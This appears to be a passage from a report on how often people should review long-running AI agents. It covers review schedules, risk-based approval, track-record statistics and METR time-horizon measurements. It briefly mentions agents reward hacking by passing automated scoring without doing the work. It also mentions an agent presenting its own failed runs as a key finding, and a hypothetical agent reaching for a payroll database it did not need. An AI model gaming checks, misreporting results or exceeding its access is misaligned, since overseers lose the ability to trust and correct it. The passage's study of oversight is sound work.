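Any compulsory check can become a formality. Shi and DiFranzo warn that constant approval can lead to habituation, fatigue and "superficial consent". Approval fatigue is a familiar problem among people who use agents.

A small calculation shows why this matters for fixed intervals. Suppose a person reviews the work every k decisions and has a probability q of catching a particular problem each time. If the reviews are independent, a problem that starts just after a review lasts on average for

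k / q

decisions. With a review every 200 decisions and an 80% chance of catching the problem, that is 250 decisions. If the reviewer looks twice as often but, being busier, catches only 40%, it is still 250. In practice the second schedule could be worse, because reviews by the same person are not independent. Someone who didn't understand the code the first time probably won't understand it the next time either.

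Defenders of fixed reviews can use the same formula to argue for improving the checks instead of reducing their number, since doubling q does as much good as halving k. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum load for each reviewer and tracking how long reviews take, how often reviewers overrule the agents and how many planted errors they catch. If the load exceeds that maximum, the organisation has to slow the system down, pause less important agents or add reviewers. Reviewers also need real power. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, the person in charge must be able to reject the work, ask for evidence, narrow its scope or allow it to resume.

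Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi also favour planted errors, but Bainbridge argued against artificially raising a computer's failure rate to keep operators alert, because she thought they would stop trusting the computer. Reviewers have less reason to lose trust in the agent if they know that some items are tests and learn afterwards which ones. Reviewers who catch most planted errors may still miss the agent's real errors if those look different.

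The harder problem is finding enough reviewer time. The agent in the earlier example was reviewed after every 4 human-equivalent hours of work, which meant a review every half hour. If each careful review takes an hour, that agent would keep two reviewers busy full time. Zechner would accept a slower agent instead, whereas *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) would relax approval requirements for agents that prove reliable. Reviewing fixed stages and reserved decisions well takes much less time overall. For example, a scientist can reasonably spend an hour on a plan that governs a whole series of experiments.

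## The case for placing review by risk and track record

People who favour placing review by risk and track record, rather than by time or task length, want a person to check the agent's work when a mistake would be serious or hard to undo. They want fewer checks on the kinds of work the agent has done reliably before.

### The Singapore Consensus

The 2026 Singapore Consensus contains one of the clearest statements of this view. It grew out of a conference in May 2026 and had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including AI developers, government safety institutes and academics. A companion report on agents sets out ten principles. According to the tenth, on human oversight, people cannot approve every action once agents carry out long and complex chains of them, so people should instead make decisions at defined points, which depend on how risky, reversible and sensitive the action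 is.

Principle 10 lists four forms of oversight. A person can approve an action while the agent waits, monitor the agent as it works, review actions in batches, or oversee the agent with help from other AI systems. Principle 10 also endorses "graduated autonomy", which means relaxing approval requirements for agents that have proved reliable, so that greater autonomy is "earned rather than granted by default".

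Developers should build the tools for oversight, including ways for an agent to pause and request human input, and should use data on agents' performance to decide when to relax approval requirements. Deployers, the organisations that put agents to use, should choose the forms of oversight that suit their situation. If agents delegate to other agents, whoever runs the software that coordinates them should keep oversight coherent across the whole chain of delegation.

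Principle 10 doesn't specify how much reliability is enough. *Toward Safe and Responsible AI Agents* (2026) adds the useful requirement that a human authority explicitly approve and document every increase in autonomy. Without this rule, an agent could gain autonomy simply because its users had stopped paying attention.

### Singapore's national guidance

IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that organisations require human approval for high-stakes actions, irreversible actions and unusual behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median. Users may also set their own limits, such as requiring their approval for any purchase above a certain amount.

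IMDA treats risk as a combination of how bad a failure would be and how likely it is. A failure is worse if the agent can access sensitive data or take irreversible actions. An agent is more likely to fail if it can choose its own steps or if its task is complex, which IMDA defines partly by the number of steps. Task length is therefore one of several sources of risk under this framework.

One of IMDA's case studies shows how a company can turn this into a policy. Dayos, a Singapore-based automation company, uses an agent to handle its internal IT requests. Before launch, it scored each type of request by how serious a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, though a reviewer audits a sample biweekly. It proposes fixes for another 30%, such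 as failed connections between systems, but an engineer must approve them. It doesn't touch the remaining 10%, which include security changes. The case study gives no error rates, so it is better evidence that companies can sort work this way than that the sorting makes them safer. Most of these jobs are also short.

### Three ways to call a person

A preset rule can trigger a review, as in the application specifications that Luo and Leon-Garcia propose. The agent can also ask for help, or an automated check can escalate an action to a person. Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, combines rules with automated checks. It can read files freely but needs approval to edit them. A developer can permanently approve a type of command, but CodeBuddy can require new approval if a later command of that type looks suspicious.

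In a hypothetical example, an agent moves a company's billing records to a new database. The task would take a human expert a month, or 160 working hours.

| Human-equivalent hour | What happens | What calls a person |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | The company's refund policies contradict each other | The agent asks which one to follow |
| 30 | The agent misreads a discount policy and builds on the mistake | Nothing |
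| 70 | The agent tries to open the payroll database, which it does not need | An automated check blocks the attempt and escalates it |
| 130 | The agent is ready to switch customers to the new database | A rule requires approval |
| 155 | The agent is ready to delete the old database | A rule requires approval |

The mistake at hour 30 gets past all three triggers. Nobody wrote a rule about discounts, the agent doesn't detect its own confusion, and an automated check classifies the file edit as harmless. If the person who approves the switch at hour 130 notices the mistake, no customer gets a wrong bill, but much of the previous 100 hours' work may need redoing. A review every 10 human-equivalent hours might have caught it by hour 40. Risk-based review is therefore better at preventing harm than at preventing wasted work, unless people also sample the routine work, as Dayos does.

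Automated checks can also trigger human review too often. If an agent takes 5,000 actions and the check wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones, a person has to deal with about 50 false alarms. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* points out that the same rate produces 10,000 false alarms per million harmless actions, so false alarms can easily outnumber real problems.

Somebody also has to decide what the agent does while it waits for review. If it keeps working, a rejection may come too late, but if it stops all work, one ambiguous action can hold up unrelated tasks. IMDA recommends denying an action by default when no supervisor can be reached, which is safer but could stall overnight runs like Zhou's.

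### How long a track record must be

Suppose every run of an agent has the same probability p of failing, and one run's result doesn't affect another's. The chance of N runs in a row without a failure is (1 − p)^N. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below p, one needs enough clean runs to bring that chance down to 5%:

(1 − p)^N = 0.05, so N ≈ 3/p

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, the exact number is 2,995 clean runs, or about 3,000. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) applies the rule to agents and requires testers to fix the number of runs in advance so they can't stop after a lucky streak.

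| Failure rate to rule out | Clean runs needed | Total work if each run is a one-hour task | Total work if each run is a month-long task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 29 hours | 2.4 years |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | About 2 months | 25 years |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | About 19 months | 250 years |

(The totals are human-equivalent working time, with 160 hours to a month.)

A short track record is weaker evidence than it looks. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) calculates that ten clean approvals cannot rule out a failure rate as high as 25.9%. This doesn't mean the agent probably fails that often, but someone who initially considered every failure rate equally likely would, after those ten approvals, put the chance of failure on the next run at 1 in 12.

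"Failure" here must mean a serious error that review is supposed to prevent. If it included every uncompleted task, an agent working at its 50% time horizon would fail half the time and could not come close to 3,000 successes in a row.

Agents could finish the 250 years of work much sooner, because they work faster than people and can run in parallel. A company with 100 agents, each doing a month's work in three days, could finish 3,000 such tasks in 90 days. But few companies have 3,000 comparable month-long tasks, and before a company could use the results to justify less review, someone would have to check each one for serious errors. At eight hours per task, that would take 24,000 hours, or about 12 years of one person's full-time work.

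By then the developer will usually have replaced the model, and IMDA suggests that a model update may call for a full governance review. Smaller changes can matter too. According to *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026), the evidence applies to a particular configuration, which includes the model, the system's standing instructions, its filters and how it retrieves information.

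Even a very good agent could fail the test. If its true failure rate were 1 in 10,000, ten times better than required, it would still have a 26% chance of at least one failure in 3,000 runs.

Engineers faced this problem long before AI agents. *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* (Schäbe and Braband, 2015) discusses when a product's service history can justify using it in a new environment. For the two most demanding safety levels, it cites a recommendation of a million operating hours and at least two years' experience. The same problem is larger for self-driving cars. Waymo had driven more than 20 million autonomous miles by the time *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) appeared, but some researchers had concluded from this kind of data that such cars were still far from showing they met their safety goals.

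### Higher stakes need a longer record

Risk and track record can be combined in a simple rule. Let p be the chance that an action is wrong, q the chance that a reviewer catches the error, L the loss if nobody does, and c the cost of a review. Reviewing the action is worthwhile if

p × q × L > c

Suppose a review costs $20 and catches 80% of errors. If an error would cost $2,500, reviews stop being worthwhile once the chance of an error per run falls below 1%, which takes about 300 error-free runs to establish. If an error would cost $1 million, the chance must fall below 1 in 40,000, which takes about 120,000 error-free runs to establish. The number of error-free runs an agent needs before reviews can stop is therefore proportional to the cost of an error.

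No realistic track record is long enough to justify giving agents wider autonomy over the most dangerous actions. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* concludes that an organisation's own data can never support wider autonomy for some actions, even if every observed outcome has been good. It recommends always requiring approval for irreversible actions that could do widespread damage. Supporters of risk-based review agree on this point with those who want to reserve some decisions for people permanently.

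### Pooling records from shorter tasks

Agents do far more short tasks than long ones, but pooling the results of short tasks does not reduce the amount of failure-free work that the 3,000-run calculation requires. If an agent has done 3,000 one-hour tasks without a serious failure, its failure rate is probably below 1 in 1,000 per hour. At a rate of 1 in 1,000 per hour, a 160-hour task, which is a month of work, has a 15% chance of at least one failure. Showing that the monthly rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 480,000 hours without a serious failure, or 3,000 months.

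Pooling makes the evidence easier to collect, though it doesn't reduce the amount of work needed. People can check an hour's work much faster than a month's, and the developer of a popular agent could combine results from many customers.

An hour in the middle of a long task is probably riskier than an hour-long task, because an agent can forget a decision from the first week or build on its own earlier mistake, as in the billing example. Pooling does not account for this added risk. *From Determinism to Delegation* (2026) calculates that an agent that succeeds at each step 95% of the time has only about a 36% chance of completing 20 steps. The calculation assumes that the steps fail independently, which the paper calls optimistic.

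The pooled runs must also differ enough to count separately. Processing 3,000 invoices in the same format is closer to repeating one test 3,000 times than to running 3,000 different tests. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* therefore treats the calculated number of runs as a minimum when an agent keeps working on the same resource.

But the runs can't be too different either. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* proposes keeping a separate record for each type of action, because hundreds of clean service restarts aren't evidence that an agent can safely replace passwords and access keys. Narrower categories make the evidence more relevant but leave less of it in each.

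Research on self-driving cars offers a way to reuse some evidence from old conditions without assuming that new conditions are identical. In an example from *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026), an assessor has seen a car handle 200 scenarios in new conditions without a failure and is 84% confident that it meets the safety target. Adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old conditions raises this to about 90%, and more evidence of that kind adds little. The maximum depends partly on how sure the assessor was beforehand that the car would do no worse in the new conditions. The same limit would apply to agents, so even many successful short tasks cannot remove the doubt about whether they resemble long ones.

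### What the record measures

A track record built under supervision may not show how the agent behaves without it. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* raises this objection to promoting an agent on the basis of human-approved runs, since the operator needs to know how often the agent will fail once the reviewer is gone. For example, a reviewer might correct which customers each database query covers and then approve it. The approval rate would be 100%, but the agent would repeat the error if left alone. The record should therefore measure what the agent proposed before anyone corrected it.

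An agent's good record can make reviewers more prone to automation bias, according to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). IMDA therefore warns that a low rate of human overrides may be a sign of rubber-stamping. But a reliable agent would also produce a low override rate, so an organisation can't use this rate alone to decide whether to relax its reviews or fix them.

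Independent checks on a sample of the work are better evidence. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) describes a method in which experts grade answers from a pilot. The organisation sets a maximum error rate for answers released without review, and a maximum chance that the rule for deciding which answers to release will exceed that rate. The method then selects the rule expected to release the most answers without review while meeting both limits.

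Relying on a track record suits tasks that are numerous and that experts can grade quickly. In the billing migration, reviewers might let the agent edit test files without approval after a few hundred of its edits pass review. But the agent will delete the old database only once, so it cannot build a track record for the action where one would be most useful.

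## How fast task horizons are growing, and whether the growth holds in real work

The projection that task length will grow from 40 hours to 400 within a year depends on time horizons doubling every 3.6 months. METR's latest measurements support that rate for tasks with clear right answers, mostly in software. In the work companies actually give them, agents start to fail on much shorter tasks, and the few available figures conflict on how fast this is improving.

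### The tasks behind the horizon

A task horizon depends heavily on which tasks are used to measure it. METR takes most of its tasks from two existing collections, RE-Bench and HCAST, and adds a set of shorter software problems. Some tasks involve writing a single function or training a classifier. Fithian's example of a short task is looking up a fact on Google, the kind of four-minute job that GPT-4 could do about half the time. Every task is self-contained and has clear instructions, and a program decides whether the answer passes. About four human experts typically attempt each task, with the same instructions and tools as the agents.

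METR chose tasks that a program can score, which lets it run each model roughly 1,000 times. But an agent can sometimes get a passing score without doing the job, which researchers call reward hacking. METR uses language models and keyword searches to find suspicious runs, and then several people read those runs and correct the scores. An evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks.

Running an agent six times on one long task is a poor substitute for testing it on six long tasks, because the outcomes of repeated runs are correlated. Fithian found that all of an agent's runs on a task had the same outcome 83% of the time, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent.

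### From seven months to 3.6

METR researchers including Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) introduced the measure in March 2025. At the time, leading models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of around 50 minutes. Horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster in 2024.

Later estimates of the doubling time vary with the starting year and the tasks. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and recalculated the trend. The table gives the new estimates, the estimate from METR's November update, and the yearly growth each implies.

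| Period and tasks | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019, original suite | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023, original suite | 165 days | 4.6 times |
| Since 2023, enlarged suite | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| Since 2024, original suite | 109 days | 10 times |
| Since 2024, enlarged suite | 89 days | 17 times |
| November 2026 update | About 3.6 months | 10 times |

The estimated growth rate depends most on the starting year, but also on the choice of tasks. Changing the task suite raised the estimate for growth since 2024 from 10 times a year to 17 times, although no new model had come out. The time horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, which made the trend line between them steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones, but it still considers the enlarged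 suite an improvement.

Kinniment and colleagues published METR's next update on 20 November 2026, with tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite. Faisal (2026), drawing on reporting by The Information, writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the length of tasks leading models can complete is now doubling about every 3.6 months. Recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

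A time horizon of a working week is at the top of the 15-to-40-hour range Cotra thought likely in January, and well below her revised forecast in March. The comparison is rough because METR has changed its tasks since then, but it suggests that growth has been fast and has not far exceeded the forecasts.

How long this growth will last is much less certain. In its original paper, METR found that an exponential curve fitted the data up to March 2025 far better than a straight line or a hyperbola, and it has seen no sign of a slowdown since. But growth that will eventually level off also looks exponential in its early stages. METR points out that if it fitted a levelling-off curve now, tiny changes in the data would produce very different ceilings. The projection of 4,000-hour tasks in two years therefore depends on growth staying exponential, which can't be tested with today's measurements.

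### Tasks that need judgment

The November update also included some open-ended tasks, and the models did worse on them. In one, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems. Its researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article. In another, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did.

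METR now rates designs by newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year ago. The update contains only a few tasks of this kind, so the improvement is hard to turn into a growth rate. Matt Putz, who contributed to the update, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

The gap plausibly comes from how developers improve models. They use reinforcement learning, in which a model practises a task many times and training strengthens whatever scores well. This works best when a program can do the scoring, as it often can in coding and mathematics. It is much harder to apply to choosing a research direction, where nobody may know for months whether the choice was good.

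METR can measure horizons best on work that a program can check, which is also where a team can most easily replace human reviews with automated ones. Horizons are least informative about work that only a person can judge, which still needs human review.

### Why long horizons are hard to measure

Estimates of the best models' horizons are very imprecise, even on well-defined tasks. METR estimated a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. One of the measure's main authors wrote in METR's clarification that he had no idea whether the true value was 3.5 hours or 6.5. The interval narrowed somewhat with the enlarged task suite but widened again with the next model. Cotra reports a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

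The intervals are wide because the suite has few tasks left that the models can't do. Estimating the length at which an agent fails half the time requires many tasks both shorter and longer than that length. The January suite had 31 tasks that would take a person eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only 5 of them and relied on estimates for the other 26. In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, it posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that suite.

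Longer tasks help measure longer horizons, but timing people on them is expensive. If four experts each attempt a 40-hour task, METR has to pay for 160 hours, or a month of one person's work, and some of them may fail. According to Faisal, most of the human times in the November suite are estimates. A horizon of "about a working week" therefore means roughly that the agent can complete about half the tasks that someone thinks would take a person a week.

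In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, an independent reanalysis posted on the forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) examined the human completion times that METR uses to measure task length. METR treats the average time of successful attempts at a task as exact and ignores failed attempts. Counting the failures makes the tasks effectively longer, which raises the models' horizons by 28% to 47%. The error could be larger if the people METR timed were systematically faster or slower than typical experts. If they differed from typical experts by as much as individuals differ from one another, every horizon would be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3.

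The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of this analysis, because multiplying every horizon by 2.3 moves the whole trend line up without making it steeper. A forecaster can nearly ignore such an error, since a factor of 2.3 is about 1.2 doublings, or a little over four months of progress at the current rate. The error matters much more to someone deciding how long to let today's agent work unsupervised, because a 40-hour horizon could really be 17 hours or 92.

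ErnestScribbler could not rule out one bias in METR's doubling time. METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger experts, who would have finished them sooner than typical experts. Those tasks would then look shorter than they are, and horizons would be growing faster than METR's figures suggest.

Fithian examined how the time a task takes a human relates to its difficulty for an AI. METR's method assumes that difficulty rises by the same amount each time the human time doubles. Fithian instead estimated the relationship from the data and found that difficulty stays roughly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Fithian's model predicted agents' results better on tasks it had not been fitted to. It changed the estimated horizons of older AI models most, and moved some of them outside METR's 95% intervals. Fithian does not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

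The longest tasks in METR's older suite were about 30 hours long, and difficulty may not keep rising steadily with length beyond that. If difficulty were nearly flat between 40 and 400 hours, a slightly better model could have a horizon ten times longer. A team that then reviewed the model's work a third as often, assuming it made a tenth as many errors, would be seriously mistaken.

Outside software, the time a task takes people may be a poor guide to how hard it is for AI. When METR tried its method on questions about videos, it found little correlation between how long people took and whether AI succeeded. Mertens and colleagues, whom Fithian cites, found that human time predicted AI success poorly across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. METR reports similar exponential trends in several other fields, but with horizons of very different lengths, and it expects horizons across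 all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude.

### Agents on companies' own work

The best evidence about real work comes from inside AI companies, which have begun to publish results. OpenAI estimates that in October 2026 its agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

Doubling the success rate in seven months is rapid progress. But 46% is close to half, so the 50% horizon on this work is probably around two to four hours. On METR's suite, the 50% horizon for one of OpenAI's own recent models is about 40 hours, roughly 10 to 20 times as long.

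The average also doesn't show large differences between kinds of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents at one company succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs, in which they watch a model being trained and look for problems. At the same company, agents succeeded at only 25% of complex coding tasks for inference, the software that runs a finished model for its users.

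Part of the gap between OpenAI's figures and METR's may come from how they count hours. METR's times are for people new to a project. Suppose a freelancer needs 12 hours for a task that takes an employee 3. An agent that completes it has then done a 12-hour task on METR's scale and a 3-hour task on OpenAI's, a fourfold gap with no difference in what the agent can do.

The choice of tasks could also lower OpenAI's success rate. OpenAI reported in September that agents were taking on increasingly complex work. If researchers give agents harder tasks of the same length as the agents improve, the success rate will understate the improvement. The choice of tasks could instead raise the rate, since people may keep the tasks they expect an agent to fail at.

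Neither explanation seems likely to account for the whole gap, because METR found a similar pattern in its own experiments. Agents did worse on messier tasks, and their performance dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of running a scoring program, which can pass code that a colleague would send back.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, tested agents on its own staff's work, such as planning research projects and designing graphics, and graded them by the standards it applies to employees. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, but Epoch would have sent all of their work back for revision if a person had submitted it. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, repeated the test with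 six newer models, and none of them met the standard either.

Reviewers have to catch errors like one GPT-6 Astra made in a pilot experiment on other AI models. It set the limit on their output too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer, and then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. An automated check for dangerous actions would not have stopped this mistake.

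Epoch's results cover one small organisation and aren't measured in hours, so they don't yield a time horizon. Like METR's, they are better for coding and data analysis than for open-ended work. They also show how quickly AI can become good enough at a task. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 now usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch has partly automated chart-making in its daily work.

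### Naam's critique

The sharpest criticism of extrapolating from benchmarks comes from the author and investor Ramez Naam in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026). Naam compares METR's trend with internal data from OpenAI and Google at an 80% success rate. METR has not measured all of these models, so he estimates their horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. His estimates are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's.

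The gap is wider still with the best model available on 1 September. Naam estimates that its benchmark horizon is 26.7 hours at 80% success, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's of about 9 minutes. Faisal puts OpenAI's internal horizon at 16 minutes, after an adjustment. Naam also argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's trend predict.

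Naam attributes the gap between benchmarks and real work to the need for tasks that a program can mark as right or wrong, which tend to be tidier than the work people do in their jobs. METR broadly agrees, and Naam credits it with trying to close the gap.

One of the three objections Naam records is that the Epoch index may not be the right measure. This is a fair worry, because his benchmark horizons are converted from another score, and the longest is in the range where METR called its own measurements unreliable. But the conversion would have to be off by a factor of more than 30 to remove the gap, and comparing METR's working week with OpenAI's two-to-four-hour tasks shows a gap in the same direction without using the index.

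Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other companies. Naam uses little or no data from Anthropic, which hasn't published comparable figures, so Anthropic's agents might do better on its own staff's work. Such a lead could explain part of the ratios of 133 and 177, which involve the best model from any company. It can't explain the ratios of 33 and 41, because those compare each company's models with benchmark estimates for the same models.

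The objection about impossible tasks is the strongest. Real work includes requests that nobody could fulfil, perhaps because the data are missing or the idea doesn't work. If 15% of tasks are impossible, an agent has to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. If more than 20% are, no agent can reach 80% at any task length. A modest share of impossible tasks could therefore shrink an 80% horizon from hours to minutes, while affecting the 50% horizon much less. That may be one reason Naam's gap is so much larger than the 10- to 20-fold gap at 50%.

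Impossible tasks distort measurements of AI capability and should be left out of them, but they should be included in the figures used to decide when to review an agent's work, because people will unknowingly give agents such tasks. On those tasks, it matters whether the agent reports that it is stuck or delivers something that only looks finished.

### Choosing a review interval from a benchmark

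Suppose a manager reads that horizons have grown tenfold in a year and wonders how much longer to leave an agent alone. The earlier model of spoiled work gives a rough estimate of the losses involved. In an invented example, an agent makes a serious error every 400 human-equivalent hours, and each review costs as much as 2 hours of the agent's work. The best interval between reviews is then 40 hours, and the team loses 10% of its work to reviews and errors combined.

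A year later, a better agent is available. If it makes errors on this team's work a tenth as often as the old agent did, matching the improvement on the benchmark, the best interval between reviews is 126 hours. But perhaps the team's work is messy and the error rate has only halved.

| What happened to errors on the team's own work | Work lost with a review every 40 hours | Work lost with a review every 126 hours |
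|---|---|---|
| They halved | 7.5% | 9.5% |
| They fell to a tenth | 5.5% | 3.2% |

If the errors only halved, moving to 126 hours cancels most of the benefit of the better agent, and the team would have done better to keep its old schedule. If they fell to a tenth, keeping the old schedule is wasteful. The right decision depends on the error rate in the team's own work, which a benchmark horizon doesn't measure.

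A task horizon also treats all failures the same. Review matters most for failures nobody would otherwise notice, such as Epoch's misread experiment. An agent that fails half its tasks but always reports the failure may need less review than one that fails a tenth of its tasks and reports success every time.

Graded samples of the team's own work are a better guide, if the manager keeps a separate record for each kind of task. If OpenAI based a single review schedule on the 46% average, people would check training-run monitoring too often and inference code too rarely. The figures also need regular updating, since a success rate that doubled between March and October will be out of date by spring.

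## Which success rate should decide how long an agent works unsupervised

How long a team can leave an agent unsupervised also depends on the success rate the team needs, even if it has measured the agent's time horizon on its own work. Most published horizons give the task length at which an agent succeeds 50% of the time. A manager who gave an agent ten tasks of that length and checked none of the results would get about five failures without knowing which ones.

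METR also publishes horizons for 80% success, which are several times shorter. Unsupervised work often needs higher rates, such as 99%, but the only horizons for those rates are extrapolations, which disagree widely.

### From 50% to 80%

METR's success curve is easiest to understand in terms of odds, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A success rate of 50% is odds of 1 to 1, 80% is 4 to 1, and 99% is 99 to 1. With t for the human time of a task and h for the 50% horizon, as before, the curve becomes

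ln(odds of success) = b × (ln h − ln t)

The logarithm of the odds therefore falls in a straight line as the logarithm of task length rises. Two points fix a straight line, so the 50% and 80% horizons together determine how steep it is:

b = ln 4 / ln(50% horizon / 80% horizon)

In METR's data file, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview has a 50% horizon of about 17.4 hours and an 80% horizon of about 3.1 hours. The 50% horizon is 5.6 times the 80% horizon, which implies that each doubling of task length divides the odds of success by about 1.7.

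The table compares it with three older models. The figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-5 are early METR estimates. The GPT-5 figures come from a LessWrong post by tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 15 minutes | 3.9 | 1.0 |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes | 5.5 | 0.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 70 minutes | 10 | 0.6 |
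| Claude Mythos Preview (early) | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours | 5.6 | 0.8 |

Most of these ratios are close to those in METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), where 80% horizons were 4 to 6 times shorter than 50% horizons. Newer models such as GPT-6 Astra have a 50% horizon of about a working week. If the same ratios hold for them, their 80% horizon is roughly 7 to 10 hours.

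The logistic curve probably accounts for part of the tenfold gap between the 50% and 80% horizons that makes Claude Opus 4.6 look unusually unreliable. In a March 2026 research note for METR, Alexander Barry counted every attempt by Opus 4.6 at a task under 15 minutes as a success. Although this can only raise the agent's success rate, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled to over 2 hours. The curve predicts almost perfect results on very short tasks, so a few failures there flatten the whole curve and push the two horizons apart. Barry also found that the curves predicted results on unseen tasks better if all models shared one slope, and Fithian confirmed this. Much of the variation in the last column of the table may therefore be noise.

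People also disagree about what an 80% horizon should mean. Jonas Moss, in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* (2026), distinguishes a task of typical difficulty for its length from a task picked at random. Tasks of the same length vary a lot, and the hard ones lower the average success rate more than the easy ones raise it, so the horizon for a random task is much shorter. For one model, probably Claude Opus 4.5, Moss's 80% horizon was about 110 minutes for a typical task and 5 minutes for a random one, compared with METR's figure of 42 minutes.

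METR researchers replied in the comments that their curve already covers both easy and hard tasks of a given length, so it should be close to the random-task horizon. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar model and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. Moss then withdrew the claim that METR measures typical tasks, but kept the low estimate. A team that can't tell in advance which tasks are hard needs the random-task figure, and estimates of that figure differ by more than a factor of ten.

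The choice between a 50% and an 80% success rate has little effect on how fast horizons appear to grow. In METR's original paper, the 80% horizon doubled every 204 days and the 50% horizon every 207. Requiring the higher rate mostly delays when an agent reaches a given task length. If the 50% horizon is 5.6 times as long as the 80% horizon, and horizons double every 3.6 months as they have recently, the delay is about nine months.

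### Extrapolating to 99%

Raising the success rate from 80% to 99% means raising the odds of success about 25-fold, from 4:1 to 99:1. On the logistic curve for Mythos Preview, each halving of task length multiplies the odds by about 1.7. Reaching 99% therefore takes nearly six halvings, which reduce the task length from 3.1 hours to about 3.4 minutes.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposes a simpler curve. He assumes that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human time, however far into the task it is. Then

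chance of success = 2^(−t/h)

and the 50% horizon works like the half-life of a radioactive substance. If an agent has a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work, it has a 25% chance of getting through both Monday's and Tuesday's. Ord's explanation is that a long task is a chain of smaller ones, and a failure in any of them ruins the whole. On this curve the 99% horizon is about 1/70 of the 50% horizon, which for Mythos Preview is 15 minutes.

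| | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview (early) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 12 hours | 17.4 hours |
| 99% horizon on the logistic curve | About 20 seconds | About 3.4 minutes |
| 99% horizon on the half-life curve | About 10 minutes | About 15 minutes |

These 99% figures are only illustrative, because 99% is far outside the range of success rates that METR's data can support. Even the 17.4-hour figure for Mythos Preview is above the 16 hours at which METR calls its measurements unreliable.

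For Opus 4.6, the two curves differ by a factor of about 30. As tasks get shorter, the chance of failure falls more slowly on the logistic curve than on the half-life curve. On the half-life curve, a task a tenth as long is about a tenth as likely to fail. On the logistic curve, it is about a sixth as likely to fail for Mythos Preview and a quarter as likely for Opus 4.6.

METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one accurately would take many more tasks, and very short ones, which are harder to design and to time people on. The result would depend heavily on the choice of method and on whether any tasks were broken. With 228 tasks, two or three broken ones would account for the 1% of failures that a 99% horizon allows. METR still expects the true horizon at higher success rates to grow at a similar pace to those at lower rates.

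An agent may not have a 99% horizon, because it may fail even the shortest tasks more than 1% of the time. Barry points out that models occasionally fail tasks that should be very easy, and cites research suggesting that people fail trivial tasks 0.5% to 1% of the time.

The half-life curve can be checked against measurements at the 80% success rate, where it overestimates both models' horizons. It puts the 80% horizon at about a third of the 50% horizon, which would be 5.6 hours for Mythos Preview and 3.9 hours for Opus 4.6. METR's figures are 3.1 hours and 70 minutes. Barry found that reasonable alternatives to METR's curve could raise the 80% horizons of recent models by up to 100%. Doubling METR's figures would close the gap for Mythos Preview but not for Opus 4.6.

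### Whether the risk of failure stays constant

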